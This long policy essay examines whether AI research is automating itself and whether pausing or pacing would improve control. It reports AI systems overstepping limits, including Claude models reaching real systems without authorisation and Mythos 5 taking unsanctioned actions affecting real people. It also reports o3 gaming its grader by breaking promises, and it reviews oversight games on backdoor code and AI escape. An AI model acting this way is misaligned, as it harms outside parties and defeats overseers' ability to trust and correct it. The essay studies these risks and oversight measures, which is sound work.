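The institute would have the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If companies crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research, stronger public defences or products for customers. AI could still improve faster than it does today. The proposal is much closer to Dean Ball's idea of pacing than to a halt.

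For now, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures. Each should address serious and irreversible harm, avoid delaying the use of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. It should also avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. The measures cover seven areas:

| Area | Main proposals |
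|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish information on automated research; require incident reports; protect whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | Write guidelines that set danger thresholds in advance |
| Verification | Develop ways to check what AI chips are doing without revealing company secrets |
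| Resilience | Invest in cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| US lead | Tighten chip controls, protect models from theft and expand power supplies |
| International cooperation | Use talks with China to draft joint guidelines |

The proposals on transparency and expertise would have helped in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that July, would make companies report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. CAISI could also place staff inside AI companies, which would address some of Karpf's doubts about evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill. Work on verification needs to start earliest. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, and warn that without it "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause.

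The case that these measures are low-regret is strongest for resilience. Secure computers help protect a hospital no matter who attacks it or how AI develops. The case is weaker for expanding power supplies and data centres, because these could also speed up frontier AI development. The institute includes them to extend the US lead, which it hopes would give the country more time to manage the risks.

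Its preference for spreading existing AI faster also conflicts with the warning about gradual disempowerment. A company that moved its chips from research to serving customers might reduce the danger from its next model while helping other companies replace their staff sooner. None of the 23 measures would track how much companies, governments and households depend on AI. The measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose would be a useful addition, and governments could begin collecting them without slowing AI development.

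## Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Amodei thinks AI research began to speed itself up around the summer of 2026, which would break the pattern of slow change that Narayanan relies on. Slow but competent institutions can plan for AI that improves at a steady rate, but they will have less and less time to react if each generation of models shortens the work of building the next.

It is hard to tell these two cases apart early on. Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months. Alternatively, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Task length would then grow by these factors:

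| After | Steady doubling | Each doubling 20% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | 8 | 17 |
| 18 months | 23 | about 1,300 |

The trend in the last column would make doublings instantaneous after 20 months, so something would have to stop it before then. But after six months the two cases differ by only about 9%, which few measurements of AI could detect. A government that waited for clear proof might then have only a few months left to act.

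### The loop and its brakes

In an AI research loop, an AI system writes the code for an experiment, runs it, interprets the result and proposes another. Engineers use the changes that work to train a more capable successor, which does the same jobs better. In full recursive self-improvement, AI does all of this without people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that point.

Four things could slow the loop. Experiments need chips, so a company with ten times as many ideas may only have a longer queue of experiments. Training also takes time, however quickly somebody wrote the code. If a new model takes six months to build and the main training run takes two of them, doing everything else instantly would make the process only three times as fast.

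Judgement also limits the pace of research, because somebody has to decide which experiments should get the chips and which results to trust. The last limit is data, and the Institute for Progress warns, in the assessment that led to its 23 recommendations, that companies could run short of it. Models might also improve mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work.

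Anthropic doubts that judgement will hold AI back for long. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, work that suits Claude well. But Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Choosing well among ideas matters more as they become easier to produce, so judgement may limit progress more at first, before that limit eases.

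### Why automating 90% of the work need not mean tenfold progress

Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Researchers who used to spend a tenth of their time on that remainder can now spend all their time on it and finish ten times as many projects. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it holds however good the AI is at its share. If the AI does its share only ten times as fast as people did, a project takes 19% of its former time, and researchers finish about five times as many.

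A fixed supply of chips reduces the gain further. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means the research work that people and AI do together, and both quantities start at 1. With ten times the labour and the same chips, research goes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). The table applies the formula to different degrees of automation, with no extra chips.

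| Share of work that AI does | AI ten times as fast as people | AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 99% | 3.4 times | 13 times |

Progress ten times as fast on the same chips would take about 66 times the labour, so AI would have to do 98.5% of the work instantly. This result depends heavily on the exponents, which are guesses. Ten times the labour would only double the speed of research if the exponent for labour were 0.3, but would raise it more than sixfold if the exponent were 0.8. Kwa also puts the growth of computing power at threefold a year, which by itself would make research 1.6 times as fast.

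Even a large speedup may happen only once. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra work the next one needs. Suppose AI already does nearly all the work, and a better model doubles the amount of AI labour. By Greenblatt's formula, research then goes 1.46 times as fast on the same chips. If each doubling takes 30% more research than the last, it takes 11% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes 60% more research, it takes 9% more time, and progress gradually slows. Whether progress accelerates or slows therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, which outsiders can hardly observe.

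### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase in lines of code could mean for research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, their output in his model is multiplied by the square root of eight, or 2.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 1.8 times as fast on the same chips. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same job, the two figures fall to about 2.1 and 1.5. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

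Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March, 130 Anthropic research employees estimated their output with the company's best model relative to working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Self-estimates like these can be wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

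Those tools are now old, and METR (2026) thinks AI likely speeds developers up today. But it considers its newer data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, partly because of which developers agreed to take part. People also use AI for tasks that would not have been worth doing without it, so they can save a lot of time on work that adds little value.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative than the amount of code, because they compare Claude with people.

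| Task | Claude's result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small model | 52 times as fast, against 3 times for a model a year earlier; a skilled person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours | The gain depends on how slow the original code is |
| Find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one | Closed 97% of the gap in performance; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models |
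| Choose the next step after a researcher's wrong turn | Better choice in 64% of 129 cases | In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, better only about 20% of the time |

In the supervision project, Claude's agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people would work in a 40-hour week. The computing cost only about $18,000, so a company could run many such projects at once.

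The 64% result in the last test is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because Anthropic picked cases in which the person had gone wrong. If researchers choose well three times out of four, Claude would improve on their choice in about 31% of all cases. At that rate, it would be a useful adviser but a poor replacement for the person who sets the direction.

Three months later Anthropic tried to measure the whole process. It sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then rated AI's share of the work in each category on a six-level scale from none to all. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It did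 none of the work entirely alone. If that 26% took people no time, and AI helped with nothing else, they could do about 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be larger, because AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. But Claude was rating itself, and nobody outside the company has repeated the exercise.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision. It also reports that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

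OpenAI's November figures measure how often agents finished tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

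Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning to give agents the tasks they do well, rather than from better models. Success on single tasks is also a poor guide to success on whole projects. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, and nobody corrects a failure. Agents would finish about one project in 2,400. At 79% they would finish roughly one in ten, and they would need about 93% to finish half. Until success rates get that high, having a person check the work between steps helps a great deal.

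A remark from OpenAI's staff interviews may matter more than the percentages. Researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for pre-training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, AI has begun to help with the part of the loop where people have their clearest advantage. The same interviewees complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

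### Has the overall pace changed?

All these figures measure parts of the work, and a company can automate many parts without improving its models any faster. The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They looked at how Anthropic's models scored on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

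Kwa's calculation from lines of code gives a similar number. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but both estimates use Anthropic's data. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the scores, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

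Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

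Evidence from outside the companies is mixed. According to the Institute for Progress, tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can produce a burst of progress by inventing a new method, even if AI is not speeding up AI research.

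Outside testers also see most models late. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the newest public model handles tasks about 70% as long as the newest internal one. A constant lag would delay evidence of a speedup but not hide it. Benchmarks that have become too easy are a bigger problem, because they can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't.

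The Institute for Progress finds evidence that companies are automating AI research, but says that even full automation might only keep the present trend going. METR's findings, published three months later, indicate that some speedup at Anthropic is likely, but don't show that it is compounding.

### Work that no model did well enough

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Its researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's benchmark index. None met the standard for an employee on any task, according to his article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2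 Astra at real work?*. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

These weaknesses are in judgement, where Anthropic also finds the largest gap. But Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not train frontier models, so its tasks only partly resemble those at OpenAI or Anthropic. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save that employee most of a day, so the test is better evidence against full automation now than against a partial speedup.

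Forecasts of when full automation will arrive differ by decades, partly because they concern different milestones. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. A simple METR model projects that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047.

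AI research could be automated by 2028 even if the panel's dates are right, since AI could master programming and experiments long before it matches the best lawyers and therapists. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the evidence described here came out. Company leaders know more about their newest models, but they also have investors to impress and targets to meet. A government would take a large risk by planning only for 2050, but treating 2028 as certain would mean trusting the companies' forecasts far more than their published data justify.

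### Measurements that would settle it

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would add capital's share of research spending and how researchers spend their time. These figures would show how far automation has gone, but not how much faster models improve as a result.

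Computing power needs to be measured across a whole company. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to such models in one type of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took over about 85% of the freed chips, so tracking only Astra would have greatly overstated the slowdown.

Companies could measure this more directly by reporting every quarter how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of performance, along with the staff, AI labour and experiments that went into lowering that amount. These figures would show whether research is getting harder faster than AI is speeding it up. Companies would probably have to give them to trusted auditors, since publishing them could help competitors.

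Randomised trials could separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster research. Many developers no longer want to work without AI, but they might accept an older model. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams using its newest model or one from nine months earlier, then compare how much useful research the two groups produced. Evaluators would also need harder tests, which they could run on unreleased models from every leading company.

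Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Repeating METR's assessment every few months would at least reduce the uncertainty. If Anthropic's progress stayed at about 1.9 times its old rate through 2027, that would suggest AI had given research a single large boost. If it rose to three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in chips or staff, AI research would probably be speeding itself up. Regulators would need the same measurements to enforce any legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

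## Whether the time gained would improve control

Faster AI research makes each month matter more, but an extra month improves control only if people use it to find faults, fix them and check that the fixes work. Amodei asks about any slowdown, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, when models were still too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. Researchers can now catch a model cheating, change its training and see whether it stops. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also wants more time for public debate.

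A company could always put off slowing down by arguing that better models teach researchers more, since next year's models would be more instructive than this year's. Amodei wants to act now because he thinks a swarm of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage within a year.

### A pause just before the danger

In September 2023, forecasters, activists and people concerned with humanity's long-term future debated whether to pause AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate, noticed that they all thought AI was dangerous but none would defend a simple six-month pause. Most expected companies to spend more than six months preparing their next large training run anyway, so the pause might delay nothing. Alexander also described a "surgical pause", in which developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous, when they would have the most capable models to study,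 and then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed.

Suppose safety researchers do one unit of useful work this year, and better AI models double their output every year, to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units. A one-year pause freezes the models while the researchers keep working at the rate they had reached when it began. Suppose also that dangerous models are equally likely to arrive at the end of year two, three, four or five, and that a pause helps only if it starts before they arrive.

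| Pause planned for just before the end of | Work it adds if in time | Chance that it is in time | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Year 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Year 5 | 16 | 25% | 4 |

Late pauses do best on average, but a pause planned for year four comes too late half the time. Developers could instead split the year-long pause into four three-month stops, one just before the end of each year from the second to the fifth. The average gain would be 3.25 units, about a fifth less than from the best single pause, and at least one stop would always come in time. But if the danger arrived at the end of year two, developers would have gained only half a unit.

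The best time to pause depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' output doubles. If better models raised it by only 20% a year, the best time for a single pause would be year two. Legislators and inspectors may not become more productive at all as models improve, so an early delay would be as useful to them as a late one and less likely to come too late.

Events in 2026 give little reason to think that developers would recognise the right moment. As Zvi points out, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had a shared message board, and understood how serious this was only after the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, models now score too close to the top of the company's best tests of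 research ability for those tests to reveal further progress.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows as quickly, a company's first training run after a one-year pause could use 2.5 times as much computing power as before the pause. The figure would be 3.3 if the total stock instead kept growing at its rate since 2022, as estimated in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

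Our World in Data estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 940 septillion operations, the highest estimate for any model. A 2.5-fold increase would raise the record to about 2,350 septillion. Training computation for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so the extra chips would allow an increase equal to seven or eight months of normal growth. If new ideas also kept halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a rate Carlsmith cites, the combined effect would equal a sevenfold increase in computation.

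That jump is roughly what the company would have gained in the same year without a pause, though it sounds alarming. An overhang can return the frontier to its old path, but it doesn't by itself push the frontier beyond it. People would have had an extra year with the earlier models, but they would lose the chance to study the models in between and repair faults while less was at stake. Carlsmith worries that built-up progress could harm a civilisation that hasn't adapted to it. The jump would probably be smaller, since researchers would have no new frontier models to test their ideas on during the pause.

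The chips might not stand idle either, because companies could use them to serve customers. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies would then have to take the chips back from paying users to make the jump. But the agents running on those chips would also need oversight. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that continued through a one-year training pause, the world could run 4.6 times as many agents by the end, each as capable as before. People who check agents' work would fall further behind even though the models had stopped improving.

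A steady limit works differently from a stop. The table compares the size of the largest training run with today's, assuming it would otherwise grow in line with chip sales.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| One-year stop | 1, then a jump to 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Half the growth rate for two years | 1.6 | 2.5 |

After two years, the stop no longer affects the size of training runs, while the steady limit has left them a year behind. The steady limit also lets researchers study the intermediate models. But it creates an overhang too, because when it ends, companies have 2.5 times as much computing power as it allows them to use. Regulators could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit gradually. If they let training runs grow fourfold a year while available computing power grew 2.5-fold, companies would take about two years to use up the surplus.

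### Quick repairs and stubborn faults

A few weeks can be enough to fix careless procedures. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had already made. The company blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier reports on its models.

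The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience when it deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a security test and asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

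Both organisations could change their test setups within weeks, but Anthropic had known about the models' two faults for longer and had not removed them. This suggests that a few extra months would improve security procedures more than alignment.

Extra time also helped Anthropic search its records. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search found no other incident as serious. However, it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior, and staff found the fourth incident only because outsiders were about to examine the transcripts.

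### Safe mainly because they are weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

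In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

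If people are safe because AI models are weak, they become less safe as the models improve. A slowdown would keep people safe for longer even if nobody did useful research in the meantime. But it would only postpone the danger, so researchers would need to develop better safeguards before the models became strong enough to do serious harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. These are good reasons to doubt METR's reassurance but weaker reasons to doubt its criticism, because an overly friendly reviewer would probably err in Anthropic's favour.

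Outside evaluators' access to internal company data also matters. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR could form its own view of the next report's claim because it saw internal data during its autumn stay at the company. Without such access, a slowdown would give outside evaluators more time, but the evidence available to them might still be too limited to answer their questions.

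### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Researchers also need tests they can trust. During reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

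*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

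| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Together, the two columns show that the model's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would score well. Anyone who tested only the copies in the last column would miss this and conclude that further training had made the model more honest. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may fail for the same reason, because a model might learn only what the grader rewards in that setting.

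This weakens the case for a late pause. More capable models give researchers more to study, but if those models are also better at working out what a test rewards, a growing share of the results will be misleading. Safety work might then grow much more slowly than in the example where it doubled every year. OpenAI's public models do receive safety training, so the percentages don't apply to them. The experiment is also a good example of time well spent, because researchers can now use its method to check whether a repair has changed what a model is trying to do.

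### Weak models that check strong ones

Developers hope that AI systems they trust can oversee more capable ones they don't yet trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and one or more opponents, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, with oversight passing through models of intermediate strength where that helps.

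| Game | The overseer's job | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 52% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 14% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9% |

A slowdown could narrow the gap between a model and its overseer. Suppose a company needs a year to learn whether it can trust a model, so its best overseer is always a year older than the model it oversees. Suppose also that models gain 400 points a year at the oversight task. The overseer then wins 9% of the time at full speed and 24% at half speed. If the company also designs the task to give the overseer a 400-point advantage, for example by letting it see records that the other model can't alter, those figures rise to 50% and 76%. In this example, better design helps more than slower progress,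 and combining them helps most.

The games are simpler than real oversight, and most of the models that played them are now old. The hidden functions were often obvious to people, and a model that acts out an escape in a game may not be able to carry out a real one. Results also varied for reasons that may be temporary. In Backdoor Code, for example, stronger models won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the malicious part better.

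### What governments did with three years

Governments have had more than three and a half years since the 2023 letter, and their record gives some idea of how they would use more time. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In the United States, President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report large training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but Congress has not passed a comparable law.

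Companies influenced the resulting legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. He was answering Nathan Calvin, who had criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, and for circulating a federal bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei defends dropping the promise as necessary for flexibility and accepts that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

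Governments have mostly used the time to find out what companies are doing. This has had some value, since a public institute founded after the letter appeared discovered Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. Governments have made less progress on rules for stopping a dangerous model. When American officials held back Anthropic's models in 2026, they relied on export controls.

This record is a reason to tie a slowdown to a result instead of a date. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim suggested a pause that would last until governments had set up a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. The pause then couldn't expire before legislators had acted. But every delay in the legislature would harm companies and patients, and Alexander noted that regulators who prevent harm usually prevent some good things as well.

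### Evidence that extra months reduce risk

Nobody can yet show how much risk a month of delay removes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and wants far more published evidence.

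OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, and they could use this time to produce such evidence. They could state in advance which faults they mean to repair, then let outsiders run the same kind of test before and after. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of the British institute's runs. If a repaired version behaved well in all 43 new runs, evaluators could be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour was below about 7%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 runs without misbehaviour. Evaluators would also have to check that the model had not merely learned to recognise the test, perhaps by changing its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark's team did.

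Companies could also measure auditors' progress by giving them models with deliberately hidden faults and recording how many they found and how long it took. If detection times fell from months to days during a slowdown, people would have a much better chance of stopping a dangerous model before it did serious harm.

None of this would prove that the slowdown had helped, because safety research also continues when development isn't slowed. A company could test whether slowing down helps by giving two equal safety teams a copy each of the same model, with one copy held fixed and the other still improving. If both teams removed faults equally quickly, slowing down would have added little. Companies should also report how many staff and chips they move to safety work, since chips freed by a slowdown may go to other models, as most of Astra's did in August.

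Publishing the evidence could speed up AI development. Anthropic says it redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed to protect information that could help other developers go faster. In response to a similar concern, Cotra says that companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, and that private sharing has proved very difficult. Some research will improve both safety and capability, and publishing it could use up part of the time gained by a slowdown. Companies could start by publishing how often their repaired models still misbehave, because those figures would give competitors very little help in training a better model.

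## Whether competing companies can slow down together

A company that stops to repair its models gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. Companies may therefore keep racing even if they would all prefer to slow down.

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, share a market worth 20 units of profit. At equal speed, they earn 10 each. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 16 and the slower company earns 4. Each company that races also raises the risk of a disaster, which lowers each company's expected profit by 4 units. The first row of the table gives A's results under these assumptions, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. B's results are the mirror image.

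| | Both slow down | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Each racer costs both companies 7 instead of 4 | 10 | 9 | −3 | −4 |
| A racing company expects a penalty of 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | −1 |

The starting case is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 10 each if both had slowed down.

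In the second row, the companies think the danger is greater, and each does better by slowing down no matter what the other does. But both have to believe this, because if B still rates the danger at 4, it will race, and A will expect a result of −3. Companies also tend to count only their own losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

A penalty discourages racing just as a stronger belief in the danger does, provided somebody detects the cheating. If inspectors catch a racing company half the time, the fine has to exceed 4 units to outweigh the 2 units the company gains by racing. If they catch it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 units, the profit of the whole market.

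Verification can help even without fines, because a company that sees its competitor racing can stop holding back. Suppose the first row shows monthly results and the companies agree to slow down for a year. A company that cheats from the start gains 2 units a month until its competitor notices, then loses 8 a month because both are racing. It comes out ahead only if its competitor doesn't notice for nearly ten months. A company that cheats near the end of the year has less to lose, so a fixed end date weakens the agreement. The example also leaves out the possibility that a few months' lead becomes permanent, which would make cheating more tempting.

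### A pause that spreads from one company to the others

Under one early design, companies would all stop when any of them found a dangerous model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for abilities such as finding software flaws or developing biological weapons. If a model showed a dangerous ability, its developer would stop training it, hold back similar models and publish no related research. Other developers would hear about the result and do the same with their own similar models. They would all resume once they had studied the ability and met a safety threshold.

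Under the scheme, a company has much less to lose by reporting a dangerous model, because it doesn't fall behind when it does. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law that required testing and pausing. A company that tests carelessly will find less to report, so the versions with a shared auditor or a law look stronger.

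The paper doesn't define how badly a model must do to fail or which other models count as similar, and both are hard to define. A low threshold for failure would stop the industry constantly, but a high one might miss the danger. Developers would also have to keep frontier models closed, since they can't restrict access to a model once they have published its parameters.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. This would have been a good chance to see whether competing companies can slow down together, but no shared rule required the others to stop when one reported an incident, and each company decided for itself what to do.

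### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI restricted Astra in August and paused training more widely in September. Both measures interrupted its work, but the company chose when each one ended. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra by October, so the August restriction delayed that model by at most three months, and a stronger version followed in November.

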